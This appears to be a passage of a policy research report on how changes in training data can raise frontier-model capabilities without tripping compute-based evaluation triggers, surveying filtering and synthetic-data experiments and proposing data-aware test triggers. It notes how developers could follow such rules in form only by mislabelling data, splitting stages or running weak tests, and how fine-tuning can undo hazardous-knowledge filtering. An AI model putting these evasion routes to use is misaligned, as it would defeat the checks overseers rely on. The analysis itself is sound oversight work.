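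Chan and colleagues then examined saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion weights, trained without added task examples. The same stages appeared in the same order. The models first chose the more frequently mentioned name, then relied on a name's position in the question, and finally compared the values. Not every model reached every stage on every task. This suggests that small experiments can predict the order in which larger models learn, but it doesn't show whether changing the training mixture would produce a jump at that size.

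The effect would probably be less dramatic with real data. Gu and colleagues' biographies all have the same form and, in most runs, the same frequency, so they cross the threshold together. A real corpus contains easy and difficult material, some of it repeated thousands of times and some mentioned once. Different parts would cross their thresholds at different times, and Gu and colleagues expect the overall transition to be less visible. They maintain that a specific fact or line of reasoning can still have its own threshold.

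*LMEnt* (2025), which tracks what models learn and forget during pretraining, finds that how often a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it, and when it appears may also matter. A late-stage mixture changes both at once, so thresholds from experiments with a constant mixture may not apply.

A frontier model also won't necessarily need less of a given kind of data than a small one. Larger models learned rarer biographies, but in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, larger models needed more variety in the training data before they moved to the general method.

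Gu and colleagues also saw similar transitions when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, but neither that nor remembering a fictional person's birthplace is much like planning a laboratory procedure. A dangerous capability probably draws on many facts and skills. It could grow gradually if some of them are useful without the rest, even though each has a threshold. If all of them are essential, the capability could appear suddenly when the model learns the last one. The experiments make a sudden gain from training data plausible in frontier models, especially in a narrow field, but they don't show how likely or how large it would be.

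### The general index and the cyber trend in 2026

The public record of frontier models gives a rougher test of smoothness. Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' common scale for its Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose from 150.0 to 162.5, a rate of about 15 points a year.

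The largest step in the first half of 2026 came in April, when GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.2 points. At the trend rate, the record would have risen 1.9 points in the seven weeks between the two record-setting releases. The difference is well within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Globaia, which charts the index, also notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

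Cyber capability looked much less steady over the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

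GPT-5.5 appears in both records. Its standard version scored 158.7 on Epoch's index, barely above the previous high of 158.6, which GPT-5.4 Pro had set in March. A developer that timed its cyber tests by a general index would therefore have had little reason to test GPT-5.5 early.

The size of the cyber jump is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure either model's limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, so its results understate what the models can do. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

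Neither Epoch nor AISI identifies a cause. Better data could have produced the cyber gains, but so could more compute or reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks. The two records show that progress can be uneven across fields while a general measure stays on trend. Outsiders can't tell whether training data was responsible because the data and amount of compute used for each model and its predecessor aren't public.

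## How far a change of data can move capability at the same compute

Researchers can separate the effect of data from the effect of compute by training the same model twice, with the same number of operations but different text. They mostly do this with small open models, because each comparison needs a fresh training run. If they also report how the score rises with longer training, readers can convert the difference in scores into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old data to match the new data's score.

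### Choosing and filtering web text

The best early comparison is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and set up a contest. The contest fixed the model design, code and settings at each of five scales, so contestants could change only the training text.

To make their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, they cleaned the pages with simple rules, removed duplicates, scored each remaining page with a small classifier and kept the top 10%. They compared it with FineWeb-Edu, which its makers had already filtered for educational value. These are the results for models with 7 billion weights:

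| Corpus | Training tokens | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The general score averages 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On both measures, the model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline did better than the one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The models are the same size, so the second used twice the compute. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline therefore improved scores at least as much as doubling the compute.

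A rough extrapolation gives a larger figure. Doubling the training on FineWeb-Edu added 3.2 points to the general score. At 280 billion tokens, DCLM-Baseline was 7.0 points ahead, equal to the gain from 2.2 such doublings, or 4.6x the compute. The same calculation on MMLU gives only 2.3x, so the estimated gain for one pair of models can differ considerably between tests.

Small choices in how Li and colleagues built the filter also mattered, with a model with 7 billion weights scoring between 35% and 44% on MMLU after 280 billion tokens. That 9-point spread is nearly as large as the 11 points the FineWeb-Edu model gained from a doubling of compute. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the results, because the MMLU score didn't fall when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the test and trained again.

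Their model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. This is their most quoted figure, but it is less useful here because the two recipes differ in more than data. Meta also trained its model on about 1,900 tokens per weight, when roughly 20 is close to the most efficient number, so much of its extra compute brought little improvement.

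Later comparisons cover more corpora. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured a 12.0x gain from data between 2019 and 2025, or 1.51x a year. Most of their corpora are selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gain came largely from better extraction and filtering.

One of their corpora, the Pile, was instead less efficient than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, and perhaps such material helps little with easy questions in everyday English. The size of the difference is doubtful because the estimate involves extrapolation. Still, a developer that calculated effective compute from tests like these could record a fall just as it began training its model on far more biomedical research.

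Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Average scores on twelve tests ranged from 8.83 for web pages with little educational value to 13.77 for DCLM-Baseline. Ultra-FineWeb, the newest corpus in Patel and Han's series, scored 13.00, below the older DCLM-Baseline, so a newer corpus isn't always better.

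Gundlach and colleagues argue that most datasets differ moderately on evaluation metrics, which is often true when the difference is measured in points. But scores can rise slowly with compute, so a moderate difference in points can equal a severalfold difference in compute, as it did between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

### Text written by other models

Microsoft's phi models, trained partly on textbook-style material generated by other models, made synthetic text prominent in pretraining. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a Phi-3 model with 7 billion weights scored 69.9 on MMLU against 66.2 for Llama 3 8B, and averaged 57.9 against 46.3 across 53 tests. Microsoft kept the training data private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from synthetic text.

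In a later controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, on ordinary web text, rewritten web text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of these. They measured loss on 15 collections of English prose.

Rewritten text alone was no more efficient than web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. In models with 1 billion weights, though, a mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

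At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the speed-up from rewritten text is a compute-equivalent gain of 5x to 10x. The web text used for comparison was unfiltered, so a developer that already filtered its web pages would probably gain less.

The figure also leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights, which needs about 14 billion operations to write a token. Training a model with 1 billion weights on that token takes about 6 billion. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic, writing them adds roughly 78% to the training compute, and the gain falls to between 2.8x and 5.6x. The addition is relatively small when the model being trained is much larger, and a developer can use the same text many times. A count of the FLOP in the training run doesn't include the compute used to write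 the text.

Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. They usually trained models on an equal mix of rewritten text and well-filtered web text. Training on the best version of FinePhrase, their final dataset, gave a score of 17.18, compared with 13.77 for DCLM-Baseline.

Their results for models of different sizes allow a rough conversion. All of these models saw 21 billion tokens, and the rewritten half consisted of mathematics problems:

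| Number of weights | Score with rewritten text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.14 |
| 1.2 billion | 15.31 |
| 2.9 billion | 15.97 |
| 6.2 billion | 16.85 |

A model with 1.2 billion weights trained on the filtered web text alone scored 11.82. The smallest model in the table beat that score with 2.4 times less compute, so the rewritten text helped at least as much as a 2.4x increase in compute.

The gain over DCLM-Baseline is harder to estimate. Interpolation between the first two rows suggests that a model with about 0.78 billion weights would match DCLM-Baseline's score of 13.77, a 1.5x reduction in compute. But switching from DCLM-Baseline to rewritten text added 1.54 points, exactly as much as enlarging the model from 1.2 to 6.2 billion weights, which takes 5.2 times the compute. The 5.2x figure is probably too high, because enlarging a model without giving it more text uses compute inefficiently.

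Rewritten text may raise scores simply because it looks more like the tests. The instructions for the table format end with a request for a question and answer about the table, and one of the twelve tests, SQuAD, consists of questions about a passage. The table format beat DCLM-Baseline by 18.72 points on SQuAD, which adds about 1.6 points to the average. That is nearly half the size of FinePhrase's lead of 3.41 points. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday inference, the table format did worse than DCLM-Baseline.

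Niklaus and colleagues accept that better data in general is different from data that more closely matches a benchmark's format. They checked for copied test material and found less overlap with the tests in the rewritten text than in its source. Leaked questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still learn a test's format without seeing its questions.

Kang and colleagues offer a better answer because they measured loss on prose, not exam scores. Their result still partly has the same problem, because they asked for some of the synthetic text in the style of Wikipedia, and one of their 15 test collections is Wikipedia articles. The gain from synthetic text is probably real, but smaller than the benchmark averages suggest.

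Text from a larger rewriting model was no better. Mathematics problems from a model with 27 billion weights gave a score of 14.76, against 15.31 for problems from a model with 1 billion. The larger model must contain far more knowledge, so the benefit of rewriting seems to come mainly from presenting what the pages already contained more clearly. Rewriting could make scattered knowledge easier to learn, but it is less likely to supply knowledge that the source lacks, a limit that doesn't apply to textbooks written from scratch.

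### Data in the last part of a run

A data mixture introduced late in training uses few tokens, so counting compute alone can miss its effect on capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The second stage was 9% of the run. A developer that tested just before this stage and counted only FLOP would record a 1.1x increase in compute by the end, regardless of what the model had learned during the stage.

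The stage also concentrates training on particular subjects. Li and colleagues ended their longest run, while the model's weights were settling, with a mixture that was 30% mathematics. In a stage as short as O'Brien's, that mathematics would make up only 2.7% of the run's tokens.

In Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, mathematical training data in the annealing stage clearly raised the mathematics scores of the model with 8 billion weights but made almost no difference to the model with 405 billion. The larger model probably had most of the skill already. If so, the result is reassuring about skills that ordinary pretraining covers well, such as school mathematics, but is much weaker evidence about rare specialist knowledge.

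Comparing scores before and after the stage doesn't isolate the effect of the new data, because developers usually lower the learning rate at the same time, which improves a model even when the data stays the same. To isolate the data's effect, they would have to finish the run twice from the same checkpoint, once with the old mixture and once with the new one, and lower the learning rate in the same way both times. To convert that effect into an equivalent amount of compute, they would also need the old recipe's scores at several amounts of compute.

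O'Brien and colleagues tried to weaken a model's hazardous knowledge further by mixing false documents about the subject, written by another model, into the last stage of training. This often raised the model's scores instead. They suspect that the documents taught the model enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better, although the content was wrong. A developer watching such a score would have had a false alarm, and one predicting the effect of the documents would have got the direction wrong.

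### Taking hazardous material out

The experiments most relevant to safety remove data. In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues searched for documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from the last stage. They then trained a model on the remaining text, repeating a little of it to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

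O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions from WMDP, a public benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but leaves out the most dangerous information. Some of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. These models showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

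The filter was deliberately broad, so the material that mattered was probably a smaller share than 8% or 9%. O'Brien and colleagues used a second classifier to review the documents flagged in the last stage, and it cleared nearly half of them.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models with and without that text on equal numbers of examples. They don't give the share of text removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

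A 2.9-point fall on WMDP would barely show in an average. If WMDP made up 5% of a general index, the index would fall by 0.15 points, less than the 0.4-point margin of error that Chen and colleagues give for WMDP alone.

They also tried adding a second classifier, which had done best at recognising harmful text in a trial on synthetic documents. Filtering with both classifiers slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in the trial. As with the false documents in O'Brien's experiment, specialists studying this question could not predict the direction of the effect.

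Neither experiment's result can be converted into compute, because neither includes measurements of hazardous knowledge at several scales. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide such measurements for medical knowledge, a harmless substitute. They removed medical text from an educational web corpus and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical articles and calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

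For the largest model, removing medical documents from the training data had the same effect in medicine as cutting compute by a factor of about 30. Removing individual medical words and phrases, wherever they appeared, was equivalent to a factor of more than 7,000. The second figure is less certain because it relies on extending the baseline curve well beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained, which span about two orders of magnitude in compute. Their method also acts directly on the loss for medical words, which they acknowledge gives it an advantage on that measure. But the filtered models did lose medical ability, scoring close to chance on two medical exams.

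The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on the rest of science and on the humanities, though they did slightly worse in biology when Rathi and Radford filtered individual words. A general measure of effective compute would have rated the two as nearly equal, although their effective compute in medicine differed by a factor of 30 or more.

The gap widened as the models grew, because the filtered models improved more slowly in medicine as compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues lacked direct evidence that data can change the exponent of a scaling curve, but this result provides it, at least within one field.

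### Whether adding material would have an equal effect

These experiments show that a modest share of the data can control a narrow capability, but not that adding the same amount of text to an ordinary corpus would produce an equally large jump.

In one sense the comparison works in both directions. If a developer had left medical documents out of one run and included them in the next, its new model would be about 30x ahead in medicine at the scale of Rathi and Radford's largest model. But developers rarely start with no medical data, since an ordinary web corpus already contains a good deal of it. Models usually learn more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones, so doubling the amount might bring a much smaller gain.

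A developer that filters hazardous text is closer to the experimental case. If a new source of data got past the filter, the next model could gain knowledge that the previous one almost entirely lacked.

Both groups also fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, to test whether an attacker could undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on medical articles and measured how much training they needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. So in a harmless field, text added at the end of training can close a very large gap.

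O'Brien and colleagues found more resistance to retraining than Rathi and Radford did. After fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, equal to 0.06% of the original training, their filtered models still resisted learning it better than models with other safeguards. The two results are compatible because Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted the kind of article it had just been trained on, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it questions. Learning a subject's language may take much less data than learning its facts.

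Knowledge is also only part of a dangerous capability. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it because their general skills were intact. A model that can search the web may therefore gain little from having the same facts in its weights. New data could matter less in practice than a closed-book test suggests, unless the information is hard to find.

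Better evidence would come from experiments that add text. Researchers could choose a harmless specialist field, start with an ordinary corpus and raise that field's share in steps while keeping total compute fixed. They would need:

- several model sizes and several random seeds, to see whether the gain grows with scale and how much it varies by chance;
- a comparison between text spread over the whole run and the same text at the end;
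- a scaling curve for that field, to convert each result into compute;
- tests that require the model to use its knowledge in a long task, in addition to recalling it.

Gu and colleagues followed part of this plan in their experiments with invented biographies, but they tested only the recall of simple facts that appeared nowhere else in the training data.

### The gains compared with the margins

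In the worst case, a missed gain of just over 1.5x could carry a model past the threshold under Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer, and any missed gain could do so under Google's 6x interval.

| Change of data | Compute-equivalent gain | Largest model or run | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline | At least 2x, perhaps 4.6x | 7 billion weights | Broad |
| Public corpora, 2019 to 2025 | 12.0x, or 1.51x a year | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Broad |
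| Unfiltered web text to one-third rewritten text | 5x to 10x | 3 billion weights | Broad |
| Filtered web text to half rewritten text | At least 2.4x | 1.2 billion weights | Broad, partly test format |
| No medical documents to an ordinary share | About 30x | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine |

Every change in the table is larger than 1.5x, and two of them clearly exceed 6x.

A developer that measures performance should detect the broad gains in the first four rows, but one that calculates effective compute from inputs will miss any gains it didn't predict. If the assumed efficiency factor left out ordinary progress in public corpora, that progress, at 1.51x a year, would use up the 1.5x margin in about twelve months. A single switch from unfiltered to partly synthetic text could use it up immediately.

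Measuring general performance, however, wouldn't catch a gain like the medical one. A 30x gain in one field is five times the 6x buffer but would barely change the average. Only a test in that field would reveal it.

The first four figures are probably too high for frontier models. Frontier developers already filter their web pages and use synthetic text, so their next improvement starts from a better baseline than the ones in these experiments. The 12.0x gain also took many groups six years, and no developer would switch from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one from one model to the next.

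### Whether the gains shrink in larger models

All the figures in the table come from small models. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model, which is more than most of the others but still a tiny fraction of a frontier run.

Several findings, most strikingly Meta's with Llama 3, suggest that gains from better general text shrink as models grow. Kang and colleagues found that mixing in textbooks seemed to help larger models less, and in their fitted curves, large models trained only on rewritten text do worse than those trained on web text. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less in large models. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a frontier developer that kept only the best pages might have to repeat them dozens of times.

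In other results, the gain from better data declines little with model size, at least up to 8 billion weights. Niklaus and colleagues repeated their comparison with several random seeds at four model sizes, and the gain from synthetic text stayed between 4.7 and 5.2 points. DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in the result, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its synthetic corpus beat a rival one by 3.1 points at 1 billion weights, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. Even when the lead in points is steady, the compute-equivalent gain can change, because the compute needed to gain a point depends on how fast scores are rising at that model size.

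In the medical experiment, by contrast, the effect grew from the smallest model to the largest. Both patterns can hold, because a larger model can get more out of poor text, and so depends less on careful selection, but its extra capacity doesn't help it learn material that is missing from the corpus. As models grow, the general quality of the data may therefore matter less, and whether it covers a specialist subject may matter more. If so, small experiments would overstate the broad gains a frontier developer could expect and understate the gains in specialist subjects.

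## Tests triggered by a change in training data

A data-aware trigger requires an evaluation when the training data changes, even if effective compute has hardly changed. It would be most useful for specialist text of the kind Rathi and Radford removed, which has a large effect on performance in one field but almost none on average performance across fields. The developer knows about such a change in advance, so it can test the model before and after training on the new text.

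Companies and regulators have published triggers for testing based on training stages and on unexpected gains in capability. A developer could also time tests by counting the text from sensitive fields in the training data or by measuring how far the overall data mixture has shifted, but these two triggers are hypothetical.

### Counting text from sensitive fields

A developer could list sensitive fields, such as virology and software exploits, and count the training tokens from each. A rule would then require a test when a field's share of the training data reached twice its share for the last fully tested model, or when the developer added a source devoted to that field. The staff who assemble the data can check for either change before training begins, but outsiders can do so only if the developer gives them access.

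Experiments by Gu and colleagues give some basis for setting the trigger at a factor of two. Doubling a rare source's share of the training data had almost the same effect as a 4x increase in compute. By their formula, a tenfold increase in share is equivalent to a 36x to 54x increase in compute. A doubling rule would therefore be about as strict for a narrow field as Anthropic's old 4x rule was for general capability. However, the formula comes from small models memorising simple facts.

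Documents from a rare field are hard to count accurately. Suppose virology makes up 0.01% of the documents, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The classifier flags 1.01% of the corpus, nearly all of it by mistake. If virology then rises tenfold, to 0.1%, the flagged share rises only to 1.09%. The developer sees an increase of 8% and doesn't run a test.

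If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.001% of other documents, the flagged share would rise ninefold. A developer can get closer to that error rate by passing the flagged documents to a second classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or by counting whole sources on a known subject, such as the archive of a virology journal.

The rule also misses any field that nobody thought to list. A collection of general laboratory manuals might teach a model more about a dangerous procedure than virology papers would. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because the model writes most of the text it learns from. The developer would have to count certain kinds of task, such as breaking into a computer system, instead of tokens.

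### Measuring the shift in the whole mixture

Instead of listing sensitive fields, a developer could divide the entire corpus into categories and measure how much the new mixture differs from the old one. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are category i's shares of the old and new mixtures. D is how much higher the average loss is when the old shares, rather than the new ones, are used as probabilities to predict the category of each token in the new corpus. It is measured in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms, and is 0 when the two mixtures are the same.

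If science text rises from 1% to 10% of the corpus and everything else shrinks in proportion, the shift is:

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats

If virology rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is also a tenfold increase, the shift is:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) = 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats

The second shift is about a hundred times smaller because virology is still a tiny part of the mixture. But in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the developer would have added 9 billion tokens of virology text.

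| Change | Shift in nats | Growth of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Science, from 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 10x |
| Virology, from 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0014 | 10x |
| General web pages, from 60% to 65% | 0.0053 | 1.08x |

A rule that required a test at 0.05 nats would catch the change in science but miss the one in virology. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would catch both, but it would also require tests for the minor change in web pages and many similar ones. An accurate count by field would catch both tenfold increases without requiring a test for the change in web pages.

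The measured shift also depends on how the developer categorizes the data. If virology counts as part of science, and the new virology papers replace other scientific papers, the measured shift is zero. If virology has its own category but was absent from the old corpus, the formula divides by zero, making the shift infinite, so even one page would trigger a test. To avoid this, the developer would have to assign each new category a small minimum share of the old corpus.

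A mixture rule is still useful for detecting large changes in fields that nobody listed, such as a sharp rise in the share of computer code. It also produces a single number that reveals little about the corpus, so a developer might be more willing to share that number with an outside auditor than to share a list of counts.

### Testing at the start or end of a training stage

Developers often change the data when they move from one stage of training to the next, so they could test at each change of stage. They would not need to classify the text to do this. An auditor with access to the training records could check whether the tests took place at those points.

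Several companies have published rules of this kind. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, Microsoft promises assessments during pretraining, when pretraining is complete and before deployment. Google DeepMind writes that finishing a pretraining or post-training run "may" trigger its automated benchmarks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes light evaluations after each post-training phase, alongside tests at every doubling of effective compute. METR notes that the example doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

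A test at the end of pretraining would show what the model can do after a late-stage data mixture, but by then the model would already have any dangerous ability it gained from that data. None of these rules specifically requires an earlier test, just before the mixture begins, that would show how close the model is to a threshold.

Stage-based rules also miss changes within a stage. A developer might add new tasks to a long RL run every week without starting what it considers a new stage. The developer also decides where each stage ends, so it could avoid a test by describing two stages as one.

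### An alarm for scores above the trend

The remaining option is to look for the effect of the data change instead of the change itself. For each sensitive field, the developer fits a scaling curve to its earlier models' losses and uses the curve to predict the new model's loss from training compute. If the new model's loss is much lower than predicted, the developer runs a full evaluation. Outside testers can use this method without being told what is in the training data, but they would need the compute figures, the earlier models' results and access to the new model.

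The developer has to decide how far above the trend a result must be to set off the alarm. Under Anthropic's old 4x interval and 6x buffer, an unnoticed gain of 1.5x could be too much in the worst case. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that gain lowers the reducible loss by 2%. If random variation around the curve is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1% of the reducible loss, an alarm set at 2% would go off by chance in 2.3% of checks. A developer that checks 20 fields at 10 points in a run makes 200 checks, so it should expect four or five false alarms.

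Raising the limit to 3% would reduce this to about one false alarm every four runs. But 3% corresponds to a gain of 1.8x, so the test would miss most smaller gains, including many above the 1.5x margin. Repeating the measurements would reduce noise in the test, but not differences between training runs.

Lourie and colleagues found that some tests have no reliable trend to compare results with. The curve also has to allow for the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. If the developer refits the curve after every model, a jump becomes part of the new baseline, so another jump of the same size may look normal.

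Published policies contain looser versions of this alarm. OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, and METR's example includes new capabilities on benchmarks as one of its triggers. According to METR, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. None of these rules specifies a predicted score and a margin above it, so the numerical alarm is hypothetical.

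### Data in existing rules and proposals

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the clearest official precedent for treating some training data differently. The order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions.

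The order required companies above a threshold to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests, including those related to biological weapons. The type of data helped determine which models the order covered, but a change in data did not trigger a new test.

The word "primarily" also left a large gap. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences, would have fallen under neither rule, even though its 10²⁴ operations on biology were ten times the lower threshold. The order's provisional test for models that could help with malicious cyber activity combined 10²⁶ operations with the size of the computing cluster, regardless of the training data.

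President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The EU's rules deal more directly with the timing of tests. Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to running light evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The chapter suggests defining these points by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and affordances include the tools it can use.

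Training data isn't on the list. The items are only examples, so a developer could add a trigger for changes in training data, and it must describe and justify the triggers it chooses. The Code is voluntary and is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Other parts of the European Commission's Code address training data. Developers may review the data for signs of tampering, and the Code suggests filtering it as one safety measure. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of the model's training data and how it differs from that of the developer's other models on the market. The description could reveal an important change, but usually too late to affect a test during training.

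Another provision could let a change in training data escape close scrutiny. Developers can use lighter procedures for a model they consider "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably add materially to the risk. The examples of such differences include architecture and capabilities but not training data. A developer that hadn't considered the effect of its new data might use this provision, though it couldn't properly do so if it suspected that the data added materially to the risk.

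In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. So they suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capability, but they didn't mention data.

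Biosecurity researchers have gone further in classifying the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. The level depends on how much the data could help a model gain dangerous abilities, such as designing more transmissible variants of a virus, and determines who may access the data. Despite the similar name, the system is unrelated to the biosafety levels used for laboratories. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) traced the proposal to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

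These levels are meant to control access, but a developer could also use them to time its tests. For example, it might require a virology test whenever data from the top two levels entered training. The developer would then be using outside experts' list of sensitive data instead of its own. That list would cover only biology, though, and a language model might also learn dangerous skills from ordinary textbooks that no one would restrict.

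Biological data may be especially worth watching. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a US National Academies report that describes biological data as the leading indicator of emerging AI capabilities. The report also found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. A new dataset in another area would be rare and noticeable, so it would make a convenient trigger. But this applies mainly to specialised biological models. General-purpose models learn from a corpus so large that a useful collection of papers can enter it without anyone noticing.

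METR quotes nine companies' rules on when to run evaluations, and none of the rules mentions the composition of the training data. Amazon promises to test again before major updates that could meaningfully improve a model's underlying capabilities. That would cover new data only if staff expected it to improve the model that much. METR's example framework has a condition about data, but it concerns access. The developer may check a customer's identity if the customer's fine-tuning data could substantially increase a model's chemical or biological capabilities.

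### Objections to data-aware triggers

The most practical objection is that data mixtures change constantly. If every change required a full evaluation, developers would either stop improving their data or stop taking the tests seriously. But a change in virology text requires only a virology test. The developer could start with a cheap automated test and continue to expert judges or human trials only if the result was worrying.

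A count should also compare the new corpus with the corpus of the last fully tested model, not with the previous version. Suppose a developer increases a field's share by 30% five times in a row. No single increase doubles the share, but together they multiply it by 3.7. A rule based on cumulative change would require a test after the third increase, when the share reaches 2.2 times its original level.

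A trigger based on the total share of synthetic text would be unreliable because that share is hard to measure. Executive Order 14110 defined synthetic content as information generated or "significantly modified" by algorithms, but it is unclear how much rewriting counts as significant. Web pages also contain text from other companies' models, often without a label.

Developers can at least keep records of their own synthetic text, including which model wrote it and what source it used. For dangerous capabilities, a text's subject probably matters more than whether a person or a model wrote it, so synthetic text about virology should be counted with other virology text. Counting by subject still isn't fully reliable, because it would have included the false documents in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

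Companies also treat their data as a trade secret. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists training data, along with model weights and customer data, among the critical assets the company protects from disclosure. This rules out publishing detailed counts, but a company could still apply the rule internally or let an auditor check its compliance. The auditor could publish only whether a count passed its limit and whether the company then ran the required test. The EU's AI Office already receives some information about training data in confidence.

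The most serious objection is that a developer could follow the rule in form only. It could label a virology archive "general science", split a stage in a convenient place, or respond to a trigger with a test too weak to find anything. A developer could also manipulate a compute rule through its choice of baseline, but a FLOP count doesn't depend on how the developer labels its data. To check the labels, an auditor could independently classify a random sample of the corpus. The sample would have to be large to detect a very rare field, because 10,000 random documents would contain only about one on a subject that makes up 0.01% of the corpus.

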